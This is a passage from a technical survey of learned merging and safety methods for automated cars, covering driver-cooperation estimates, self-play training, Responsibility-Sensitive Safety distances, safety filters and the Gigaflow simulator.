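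A planner that used a neural network to predict the other cars' movements also worked. In a harder test, where half of the other cars stopped and started at random, the planner succeeded in 81% to 99% of runs, and the policy trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in 80% to 87%. However, the planner only had to enter the lane, while the policy also had to stay there for five seconds. The planner was slower, taking 24 to 29 seconds on average compared with 16 to 18 for the policy.

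### Estimating whether a driver will yield

Sensors measure the position and speed of the car behind but not its driver's willingness to yield. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, represented this hidden quantity as a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1. A simulated driver on the main road makes room if

merging car's time to the merge point < c × driver's own time to the merge point

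If the merging car is 3 seconds from the merge point and the driver is 4 seconds from it, the driver yields only if *c* is above 0.75. A driver with *c* = 0 ignores the merging car until it has crossed the merge point.

The merging car keeps a running estimate θ of the probability that a driver is cooperative. Twice a second, it predicts how the driver would move if cooperative and if not, and compares both predictions with what happened:

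new θ = P₁θ / (P₁θ + P₀(1 − θ))

P₁ is the probability of the observed movement if the driver is cooperative, and P₀ is the probability if the driver is not. Suppose the model predicts that a cooperative driver would now be travelling 1 metre per second slower than an uncooperative one, and the measured speed is 0.2 metres per second above the cooperative prediction. With the error margin Bouton and colleagues used, and counting speed alone, this observation is about 1.35 times as likely if the driver is cooperative. An initial estimate of 50% that the driver is cooperative rises to 57% after one such observation and to 82% after five.

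The same formula shows why edging forward helps. If the merging car hangs back and would reach the merge point after the other driver, cooperative and uncooperative drivers both continue as before. P₁ then equals P₀, and the estimate doesn't change however long the car observes the other driver. The estimate can change only when the merging car is on course to arrive first, because only then would a cooperative driver slow down.

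Bouton and colleagues ran each method through 1,000 merges with gaps that could be under 2 metres. A policy that received only positions and speeds collided in 2% of them. Adding the estimate θ reduced this to about 0.6%, roughly the same rate as a policy given the true cooperation levels. They also tested a planner that searched through possible futures while driving. When it assumed that every driver would yield, it was the fastest method but collided much more often. Assuming that none would yield made it the slowest method and the one that most often ran out of time, and it still had many collisions.

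A policy that started training in dense traffic learned to stay still on the ramp, because this avoided every collision penalty. Bouton and colleagues therefore began with lighter traffic, where early attempts to merge sometimes succeeded, and increased the density later.

### Training against drivers who also learn

In these experiments, the surrounding drivers followed a formula, and a policy can overfit to that formula. One remedy comes from behavioural game theory, which describes players by how many steps they reason ahead about each other. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) turned this into a training schedule in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*.

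The level-0 drivers followed hand-written rules. The level-1 policy learned to change lanes among them to get past a stopped car. The level-2 policy learned to keep its lane while level-0 and level-1 cars tried to push in, and the level-3 policy learned to change lanes in traffic that included level-2 cars. Training continued in this way to level 5. Each policy trained against a mixture of all the lower levels, whereas the standard theory uses only the level immediately below.

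All three lane-changing policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs. The level 3 and level 5 policies performed better than the level 1 policy with drivers that were not in their training, but level 5 was hardly better than level 3. Collision rates stayed above 2%, and Bouton and colleagues concluded that none of the policies had learned to drive safely.

In self-play, copies of the policy drive the surrounding traffic, which provides varied opponents without a fixed sequence of levels. Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, used it to train a policy for a double merge, where some cars have to move left while others move right. The policy first trained among rule-based drivers. Tang then added copies of it to the traffic and continued training, and later added copies of the improved version as well. The table gives the share of successful merges in each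 kind of test traffic, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Driver tested | Rule-based traffic | Half rule-based, half first-stage policies | Mostly self-play policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 62.8% (0.8%) | – | – |
| First-stage policy | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) | – |
| Policy after self-play | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 98.2% (1.4%) |

Tang reports an improvement from 63% to over 98%, but those two figures come from different traffic. In rule-based traffic, success rose from 62.8% to 93.2% and collisions rose from 0.8% to 6.0%. The hand-written rules had mostly failed by not completing the merge. Self-play clearly helped with unfamiliar drivers, since the first-stage policy's collision rate had tripled in traffic with other trained policies. But the highest success rate comes from traffic in which self-play policies drove 70% of the other cars, so it is weak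 evidence of how well the policy would merge among people.

### Two cars on a narrow street

On a residential street with parked cars on both sides, two oncoming cars may have equal rights and too little room to pass. One has to pull into a space between the parked cars. Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, trained policies for this encounter with a reward that includes the other car's progress. When the cars are within 80 metres of each other, the reward at each step is proportional to

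(1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed

Here *c* is the policy's own cooperativeness, from 0 to 0.5. A policy with *c* = 0 is rewarded only for its own progress, while one with *c* = 0.5 gets the same reward whichever car goes first. Each policy receives its own value of *c* but not the other car's, so it has to predict from the other car's movements whether that car will pull over.

The best policy got through in 99.5% of runs when its own *c* was 0.3, whatever the other car's *c*. A hand-written rule based on distance succeeded in 89% of runs, and one that calculated where the cars could meet succeeded in 96%. Those rules failed mainly in nearly symmetrical situations, where both cars had the same options and chose the same one. The trained policies could break the tie, and Killing and colleagues attribute this to the way the policies responded to small details of the other car's movement.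 The trained policies did about as well against policies from separate training runs, though these came from the same algorithm and are a weaker test than human drivers.

### Why uncoordinated cars cannot rule out a collision

Merging has the same symmetry problem. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes it as an "anti-coordination task", in which one car must go first and the other must drop back. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schester and Ortiz, 2024), which studies ramp entry, cites an earlier theoretical result that no controller can guarantee two cars will never collide without coordination between them.

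In a simplified case, which is not the original proof, two identical cars approach the merge point at the same speed and from the same distance. If both follow the same fixed policy, both speed up or both slow down, and the conflict remains. If the policy instead chooses at random, the cars still match at least half the time. With six chances to choose before the merge point, the probability that they match every time is at least 1 in 64. A longer ramp gives them more chances, which lowers this probability but never to zero.

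A priority rule sets in advance which car must give way, but in dense traffic a merging car that always gave way would never get in.

Schester and Ortiz trained cars to control their speed on a ramp that narrows into the traffic lane. In the full version, two cars on the ramp met two or more in the lane. No cars collided on ramps of 60 metres or longer, except from one starting position on the 100-metre ramp, where half the runs ended in a crash. On a 50-metre ramp, between 17% and 60% of runs from three starting positions crashed. They cite a recommended ramp length of 256 metres, so most of the failures happened on very short ramps.

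The best version appeared after about 4.3 million of 10 million simulated merges, and more training did not make the cars safer. After about 7 million merges, the policies for both the merging cars and the traffic had settled on braking as hard as possible in every situation.

One premise of the theoretical result would no longer hold if cars could communicate. *Z-Merge* (2025) trains merging cars with traffic information collected by roadside units and reports improvements in safety and traffic flow in simulation. Drivers without such a link would still have to infer what others intend from how they move.

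### Interactive merging in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners probe other drivers more deliberately. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) combines a conventional planner with a neural network that predicts several possible reactions to each path the car might take. Widely spread predictions raise a path's estimated collision risk. Edging forward tends to produce a clear reaction, which narrows the predictions and lowers that risk, so the planner probes without a separate reward for probing.

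In 20 simulated on-ramp runs with drivers of varying cooperativeness, the planner had no collisions. Three simpler versions, which modeled the car's influence on other drivers but overestimated how much they would yield, collided in 15% to 25% of runs. A version that left out this influence collided in 10% and took 11.5 seconds to merge, compared with 8.3 for the planner. With only 20 runs, the planner's true collision rate could still be above 10%. The comparison still shows that relying on others to yield is dangerous for planners as well as for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

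Freezing also remains common. *CARGO* (2026), which trains several cars together, cut collisions in the densest traffic by more than half compared with the best alternative. But successful merges rose from 19% to only 31%, and many runs ended with neither a crash nor a merge. Saxena and colleagues' 90% came from a different simulator and task, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

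When gaps do appear in traffic, learned policies can wait for them. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the trained car slows down to let a fast car pass and then joins behind it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) changes its reward for on-ramp merging to explicitly count completing the merge. This discourages freezing, but a policy can also complete more merges by relying on other drivers to prevent a crash.

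### Asking for room and forcing others to give it

Simulated drivers make that strategy unusually reliable. In Saxena and colleagues' simulator, even aggressive drivers always slow down for a car directly in front of them. The policy may have done almost as well among aggressive drivers as among cooperative ones because they all braked once the merging car's nose was in the lane. The least cooperative drivers in Bouton and colleagues' 2019 study also brake once the merging car has crossed the merge point. On a real road, the driver behind may be looking at a phone and fail to brake. Tang warns that a policy trained among drivers who always yield will learn to be "ultra aggressive".

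The rewards do little to discourage merges that force other drivers to brake. Saxena and colleagues' published reward formula has no term for collisions or for braking by others. Schester and Ortiz penalise collisions and the merging car's own changes of speed, but not the braking it causes. Bouton and colleagues' 2019 reward gives +1 for reaching a goal 50 metres past the merge point and −1 for a collision, and both lose 5% of their value every half-second. Suppose a crash would happen at the merge point, about ten seconds before the car would reach the goal. Merging five seconds sooner is then worth a collision risk of about 10%. The trained policies crashed far less often than that, but the reward is the same whether another driver chose to make room or had to brake to avoid a crash.

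The word "abruptly" in the Vienna convention's definition of giving way distinguishes merges that require a small adjustment from those that force another driver to brake hard or collide. Suppose a car joins at 6 metres per second in front of one travelling at 10, and the driver behind takes a second to react. If the gap is 12 metres, 8 remain when that driver starts to brake, and braking at 1 metre per second squared is enough to avoid a collision. If the gap is 6 metres, only 2 remain, and the driver has to brake four times as hard.

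A penalty for disturbing other drivers captures part of this difference. Killing and colleagues describe an earlier merging study that considered other cars only when the merging car made them brake hard. Such a penalty would discourage the 6-metre merge but not the 12-metre one. The reward that Killing and colleagues use counts the other car's speed, so any slowing lowers it. If applied to merging, it would discourage a car from accepting a gap that another driver had freely offered.

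Both measures depend on how the other driver reacts. A driver who sees a pushy car coming may back off early and brake gently, so the pushy car receives almost no penalty. If the simulated traffic learns to do this, the penalty for intimidation shrinks as training goes on. A driver who never reacts also causes no penalty until there is a crash. A better test is whether the merge would have been safe if the other driver had refused to make room.

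*High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021) builds a strict version of this test into the car. The learned policy decides only whether to press on, hold speed or slow down during the approach. A separate planner lets the car enter only if it can clear the conflict area half a second before the next car could arrive, even if that car accelerates hard. The car can therefore show that it is trying to merge, but the other driver can still refuse to make room.

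There were no collisions in their tests, and cooperative drivers still helped the car. In traffic averaging 8 metres per second, its average time fell from 13.3 seconds when 10% of drivers were cooperative to 9.4 seconds when 70% were. But the cooperative drivers in this simulation slowed towards a complete stop, which left a wide gap. Drivers in a real queue may ease off by only a few metres, and the strict test would then keep the car waiting. Bouton and colleagues had set no minimum gap in their level-k experiment for a similar reason. Large gaps were so rare that requiring one would have made the merge fail.

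A less strict test could let the car enter when the driver behind would need to brake only gently after a normal reaction time. In the example above, it would accept the 12-metre gap and reject the 6-metre one. The test still relies on the other driver to brake. If that driver isn't paying attention and the closing speed is 4 metres per second, the merging car has three seconds to speed up or pull back from the 12-metre gap, compared with one and a half from the 6-metre gap.

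## Learned decisions inside fixed safety limits

A hard constraint is a limit on the car's movement that lies outside the learned part of the system. For example, a test can reject every unsafe gap, whatever reward the car would gain by taking it. A penalty for making the driver behind brake is weaker, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh it. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued that automated cars need hard constraints because a penalty alone cannot make accidents rare enough.

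### Why a penalty for accidents is not enough

Suppose an ordinary journey scores between −1 and 1 and a journey with an accident scores −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average score by pr. When pr is small compared with the ordinary scores, accidents hardly affect which policy scores best.

If the penalty for crashing is too small, training can favour a more dangerous policy. In an invented overtaking example, a completed overtake scores 1 and an abandoned one −1. A careful policy completes 80% of its overtakes and crashes once in a million attempts, while a pushy one completes 90% and crashes once in 10,000. Before any crash penalty, they average 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty of 1,000 per crash lowers those averages by 0.001 and 0.1, so the pushy policy still scores higher and training will favour it, even though it crashes 100 times as often. The careful policy scores higher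 only if the penalty exceeds about 2,000.

The rarer accidents have to be, the larger this penalty must be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that r must be much greater than 1/p. They suggest a p of one in a billion, so r has to be far above a billion. If r were exactly a billion, accidents would lower the average score by only 1 point, the difference between a perfect journey and a mediocre one.

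Penalties of this size make the reward extremely noisy. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and an accident contributes roughly r² with probability p. The paper derives a lower bound:

variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

For p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10⁹, the first term is 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁸ = 10⁹ and the second is about 4. The variance is therefore about 10⁹, compared with at most 1 for ordinary journeys alone.

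A training batch of a million simulated journeys has a 99.9% chance of containing no accident, in which case the policy learns nothing about avoiding one. If the batch does contain an accident, it lowers the average by 1,000 points and outweighs all other differences between good and bad driving. Estimating the average to within about 0.1 points takes at most 100 journeys if accidents are ignored, but about 100 billion if they are included.

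Engineers often reduce such noise by subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward they expect, from each score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would not be enough, because the baseline estimate is subject to the same noise. Any algorithm needs a billion journeys on average to encounter one accident.

The argument applies to rewards that penalise only accidents. Designers can also penalise risky situations, such as following too closely, which occur on many more journeys. But the policy then learns to avoid only what the designers defined as risky.

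### Desires and the double merge

The 2016 paper instead divides the driving policy into a learned part and a planner that does not learn. The learned part chooses "desires", which are a target speed, a position across the road, and a label for each nearby car. The label specifies whether the planner should give way to that car, go ahead of it, or keep an offset from it.

The planner then looks for the path that best fits the desires. Each path consists of ten positions, a tenth of a second apart. Its cost rises as it departs from the target speed and position, and each label adds a cost of its own. For a car that should go first, this cost is

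max(0, other car's arrival time − own arrival time + 0.5)

where both times refer to the point at which the paths cross. If the other car gets there after 0.5 seconds and the planner's own car after 0.6, the cost is 0.4. It falls to zero once the planner's car arrives at least half a second after the other. For a car that should go second, the formula swaps the two times.

The planner can trade these costs against one another, but not against the hard constraints. It rejects any path that leaves the road or passes close to where another car is predicted to be at nearly the same time. The reward no longer needs a billion-point penalty and can mainly measure comfort and progress through traffic.

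Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this design to the double merge, the crossing of two traffic streams on which Tang later tested self-play. With seven possible positions across the road and ten nearby cars, there are 7 × 3¹⁰ = 413,343 combinations of desires for every target speed. An option graph breaks this choice into a sequence of small ones:

1. Is the car in the merge area or still approaching it?
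2. Should it stay in its lane, or change to the left or right?
3. If it should change lanes, should it go, push or stay for now?
4. Should it keep its speed, accelerate or slow down?
5. For each nearby car in turn, should it give way, take the way or keep an offset?

For a car moving from lane 2 to lane 3, "go" sets the target position to 3, "stay" leaves it at 2, and "push" sets it to 2.5, on the line between the lanes. Moving toward that line signals that the car is trying to merge, much as edging forward did for the learned policies in dense traffic. The hard constraints stop the car from moving into space that another car is predicted to occupy.

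The graph also shortens the stretch of driving over which the policy has to learn. A car that starts preparing 300 metres before a 100-metre merge area, at 16 metres per second, makes about 250 decisions at ten per second, and the noise in training grows with that number. Once the policy has chosen "go", its labels for the other cars can be evaluated over just the next two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 decisions. The policy can also make its higher-level choices just once a second.

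The policy learned first by imitating human drivers and then through self-play. One group of simulated cars learned while the other stayed fixed, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. The reward covered completing the merge, smoothness, and the comfort of other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used proprietary software and data, published videos of the result, and called it a "demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". They made a strong case for the design but gave no success or collision rates to show how well it works.

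The planner's protection also has a gap, because the paths in the demonstration cover only one second. A car travelling at 16 metres per second needs two seconds to stop, even when braking hard at 8 metres per second squared. A path can therefore be clear for its whole length and still end too close to the car ahead to avoid a crash.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A year later, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed limits that cover the whole manoeuvre until the cars have stopped, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They developed this model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS is still the best-known set of such limits. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*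 (2026) both build on it.

RSS interprets the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. It puts five rules into mathematical form:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

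Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted limits that engineers could verify mathematically, because the rarity of accidents is a problem for road tests as well as for training. They estimated that showing a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

For the first rule, the safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

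d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst within set bounds. The front car brakes at its maximum rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate *a* during its response time ρ and then brakes at only its minimum rate *b*. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

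*Balancing Progress and Safety* gives values chosen to stay close to those of RSS. The response time is 0.3 seconds, acceleration is 6 m/s², the rear car's minimum braking is 4 m/s² and the front car's maximum braking is 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car covers 6.3 metres while responding and 59.4 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The safe distance is therefore 40.7 metres.

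If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has 0.3 seconds to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that always does this never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. They also prove that if all road users followed RSS, there would be no collisions.

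Suppose the designers assume that the front car never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared. The safe distance shrinks to 32.3 metres, although the road and the cars are the same. If the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a rear car that responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the formula allows hits it at about 29 km/h. If the designers instead allowed for a front car that stops instantly, the safe distance would be 65.7 metres, the same as for a car already standing still.

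Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. Under RSS, regulators would therefore still have to judge what "reasonable care" requires, but they would express that judgement as a few numbers that people can inspect and debate.

The same numbers determine which merges RSS allows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car without priority enter, even if this affects another car's movement, as long as the other car can stop in time. In the previous section's example, a car merged at 6 metres per second in front of one travelling at 10, with a gap of either 12 or 6 metres. With the values above, the safe distance is 18.4 metres, so RSS would rule out both gaps. The 12-metre gap had seemed acceptable because the driver behind needed to brake only gently, but RSS also requires enough distance in case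 the merging car brakes hard as soon as it has joined.

If the designers assume that the driver behind would brake at 7 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 11 metres and the 12-metre gap becomes acceptable. If they also allow that driver one second to respond, the safe distance rises to 29 metres. In dense traffic, an RSS limit can therefore determine whether a car merges, however well the learned part has judged the other drivers.

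### Objections to fixed limits

Safety limits set for the worst case can make a car drive too cautiously. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that using a single worst-case distance for both an icy hill and a flat, dry road would probably produce a car that people don't want to use. In the 72 km/h example, a rear car that could brake at only 1 metre per second squared would need a gap of 219 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a formal introduction to the model, says the responses the model requires can hurt comfort and fuel efficiency. *ScenePilot* calls the distances intentionally conservative and notes that a car can sometimes avoid a collision by braking and steering together when braking alone would fail.

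Defenders reply that developers can adjust the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" that can match local expectations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet, icy or snowy roads. The car can then drive less cautiously in good conditions, but it has to recognise ice before it needs to brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* warns that a change in the environment can put cars in danger even though each has followed RSS.

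Another option is to estimate the values from traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other road users will move, infers limits on braking and acceleration from their past movements, partly to avoid excessive caution. But past movements mostly show how hard people usually brake, and a safety limit also has to cover the rare times someone brakes harder.

Another objection is that RSS relies on other people behaving reasonably. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, and motorway drivers often follow much more closely than that. RSS therefore lets a car assume that the driver ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that driver swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, the following car may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible for such a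 crash.

They reply that the fifth rule requires the following car to swerve too if it can do so safely, and that the crash could not happen if everyone followed RSS. But the fifth rule helps only when there is free space alongside, and not everyone follows RSS on roads that automated cars share with careless drivers.

Pedestrians raise the same difficulty. If someone is waiting at a crossing with a red light, RSS allows an approaching car to keep its normal speed, on the assumption that the person will stay on the pavement. If the person steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. A careful human driver who saw a small child waiting there might slow down anyway.

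*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises RSS for assigning responsibility for a collision to a car that departed from the prescribed response, even if its departure helped other road users.

Finally, the formula assumes that the car's measurements are correct. If the sensors measure a gap of 42 metres when the real gap is 32, the check in the 72 km/h example passes even though the car is almost 9 metres too close. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. If each system misses a hazard once in 30,000 cases and their errors are independent, both miss it about once in a billion cases. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensors. However, heavy rain or fog can impair several sensors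 at once, in which case their errors are no longer independent.

### Constrained training and safety filters

Developers can also use RSS distances as a penalty in the reward, as *Balancing Progress and Safety* did for junctions without traffic lights. With the penalty, collisions fell from 35.5% to 19.6% of runs in the lightest traffic tested and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the densest. But the policy had apparently learned to avoid some cars by driving off the road. The car left the road in 7.3% of runs in the lightest traffic, up from 0.2%, and in 12.8% in the densest, up from zero.

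In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy maximises its reward while keeping a separate safety measure, such as the average number of collisions or near misses, within a limit. The common Lagrangian method subtracts this measure from the reward, with a weight that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a limit on the average doesn't prevent individual unsafe actions. For example, a policy can crash and still stay within a limit of one collision per 100 journeys.

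A safety filter, or shield, acts while the car is driving. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines it as a mechanism that continuously monitors the system and changes an intended action when it detects a risk. Most filters either let an action through, if its safety margin is large enough, or override it.

Tomashevskiy combines the two ideas by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. If a budget of 10 has to last 100 steps, each step may use 0.1. If the first 50 steps use up 8, each remaining step may use only 0.04. The filter also becomes stricter in dense or changing traffic. Across four simulated driving tasks, it cut a trained policy's average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. In merging, the rate fell from 11.2% to 1.2%. The filtered cars came closer to other vehicles or road edges than the unfiltered ones in all four tasks,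 so the filter did not work simply by keeping cars further away.

Other filters have produced similarly low collision rates. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combines a filter with constrained training and reports two collisions in 400 runs in medium traffic. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) tested connected cars in 100 runs and found no crashes in light or moderate traffic, though with so few runs the true crash rate could still be as high as 3%. Average speed was 2.4% higher than without the filter in light traffic and differed by 0.78 metres per second in moderate traffic.

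A filter can matter less than how well the policy interprets the traffic. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared several methods on left turns, right turns and straight crossings at a junction without traffic lights. A run counted as "frozen" if the car neither crashed nor arrived within 25 seconds.

| Method | Collisions | Frozen | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
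| Penalty for closeness in the reward | 13.7% | 1.4% | 9.6 m/s |
| Lagrangian method | 12.6% | 1.7% | 9.3 m/s |
| Basic policy | 15.2% | 1.5% | 9.4 m/s |
| Basic policy with risk correction | 7.6% | 1.7% | 8.9 m/s |
| Policy with improved network | 4.3% | 0.0% | 8.5 m/s |
| Improved network with risk correction | 1.6% | 0.5% | 8.4 m/s |

The risk correction adjusts an action when a separate network predicts that the danger is too high. It halved the basic policy's collisions but slightly reduced speed. However, a policy network that better identified which surrounding cars mattered reduced collisions further without any correction. The correction also relies on a learned estimate of danger, so it can fail in ways that a fixed formula would not.

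Tomashevskiy's guarantee assumes a safe alternative is always available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* tested what happens when other drivers remove that alternative. In some tests, cars in the next lane could suddenly force their way in front of the trained car. The table shows the share of test runs on a two-lane road that ended without a collision.

| Method | Normal traffic | With forced lane changes |
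|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Lagrangian method | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| Action checking | 100% | 38.0% |
| Takeover by a rule-based driver | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| The paper's own system | 100% | 92.9% |

Action checking goes through the possible actions from highest to lowest expected reward and takes the first that meets a safe-distance rule similar to that of RSS. This filter prevented every collision in normal traffic, but a car that cuts in can make the gap unsafe before the filter has any action to reject. The paper's own system has the same weakness. If the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the next lane is not clear, the only action it permits is holding the car's speed. On a three-lane road with forced lane changes, the system collided in 13.4% of runs. These results also leave out sensor errors, since the simulator supplied the exact position of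 every car.

Unlike action checking, the system switches to a different network when the safety check rejects an action. It contains 11 networks, most of them trained with one or two of the possible actions missing, and the next action comes from one trained to drive without the rejected action. The benefit is clearest when a car has to leave the motorway in normal traffic. Action checking avoided a collision in 99.7% of runs but took the exit in only 42.3%. The paper's system had no collisions and took the exit in 80.2%.

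## Which traffic rules emerge from self-play

A fixed limit can keep a car from entering a gap that is too small, but it doesn't teach the car when to yield. Self-play might teach this without a written rule. If all the cars in a simulated town learn at the same time, they may develop workable conventions, as Tang's policies did for a double merge.

### Gigaflow

Most later experiments build on the one in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). Its simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight street maps and gives each a destination, often with waypoints along the route. One neural network controls all of them, from large vehicles to cyclists and pedestrians. Training used no scripted traffic scenes or recordings of human driving. Gigaflow runs 38,400 of these simulations at once on eight graphics processors. In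 under ten days, the network drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving.

A road user earns 1 point for reaching each waypoint and 1 for reaching its destination. It loses points for collisions (more at high speed), leaving the road, crossing the stop line at a red light, reversing, and accelerating or turning harshly. It also gets smaller rewards for moving forwards, following the lane's direction and staying near its centre. The reward has no term for giving way, keeping a safe distance or letting a pedestrian cross.

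At the start of each run, every road user draws most of its weights on these terms at random and receives them as part of its input, a method called reward conditioning. The collision weight ranges from 0 to 3 and the red-light weight from 0 to 1. A driver with a red-light weight near 0 loses almost no reward by running a red light, so the network learns to run red lights when it receives a low weight and to stop when it receives a high one. Some drivers are cautious, others run lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Road users can't see each other's weights, so the network has to learn to cope with all of these drivers.

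Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The researchers wanted a defensive driver that could stay safe without other people's cooperation. This addresses Tang's warning that a policy trained among drivers who always yield will become too aggressive.

The policy learned several familiar driving conventions that were not specifically rewarded. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other but rarely got across from the far lanes, and after 100 billion, they all got through reliably. The policy also learned to turn across oncoming traffic, use crowded roundabouts and zip merge, the unwritten custom of letting cars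 in one at a time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the zip merges from watching the simulation and do not measure how strictly the cars took turns.

Stopping at red lights did not emerge in this way. It required a penalty and a limit on how long red lights lasted in training, because training discounts later rewards and so discourages long waits. The policy acts every 0.3 seconds in training, and each step multiplies later rewards by 0.999. Suppose the rewards beyond a red light are worth 4 points. Waiting 10 seconds lowers their value by about 0.13 points, and waiting a minute lowers it by about 0.73. A driver with a red-light weight of 0.5 would therefore wait for 10 seconds but not for a minute, so no red light in training lasted longer than 10 seconds. The policy has no memory of how long it has been waiting, which helps to explain why it also stops at longer red lights in tests.

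Without further training, the policy beat the best previous results on three benchmarks. One was Waymax, which simulates scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 of these scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of them both avoidable and the policy's fault. In the rest, either a simulated car made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the policy's car, or the scene began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

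### Choosing the weights of a careful driver

After training, a developer selects a driving style by fixing the weights. To test long-term safety, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 cars in each world and gave every car the highest weights used in training for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. On average, a car drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit something or left the road. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

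These figures measure different things. The simulated count is stricter because it includes light contacts that nobody would report to the police. But all the vehicles in the test were too wide to represent pedestrians or cyclists, no car had to recognise anything from camera images, and every surrounding car had the same careful weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that the policy must be adapted to real roads before they can make claims about driving there.

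The reward weights do not penalise risk especially heavily. At 10 metres per second, this careful driver loses 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 points for a collision. If rewards worth 4 points lie ahead, reaching them three seconds sooner is worth about 0.04 points, so pushing ahead increases the expected reward as long as it carries a collision risk below about 1%. The trained policy crashes far less often than that, presumably because it can usually avoid a crash with almost no delay. It is careful compared with the other drivers in training, but nobody derived its weights from a legal duty of care.

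Raising the reward weights also stops helping beyond some point. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a reward-conditioned policy and used different weights to define aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. In rule-based traffic, the aggressive driver collided most often, while the normal and cautious drivers collided equally rarely. The cautious driver gave a much less comfortable ride than the normal one because its low speed limit and large following gap made it adjust its speed constantly.

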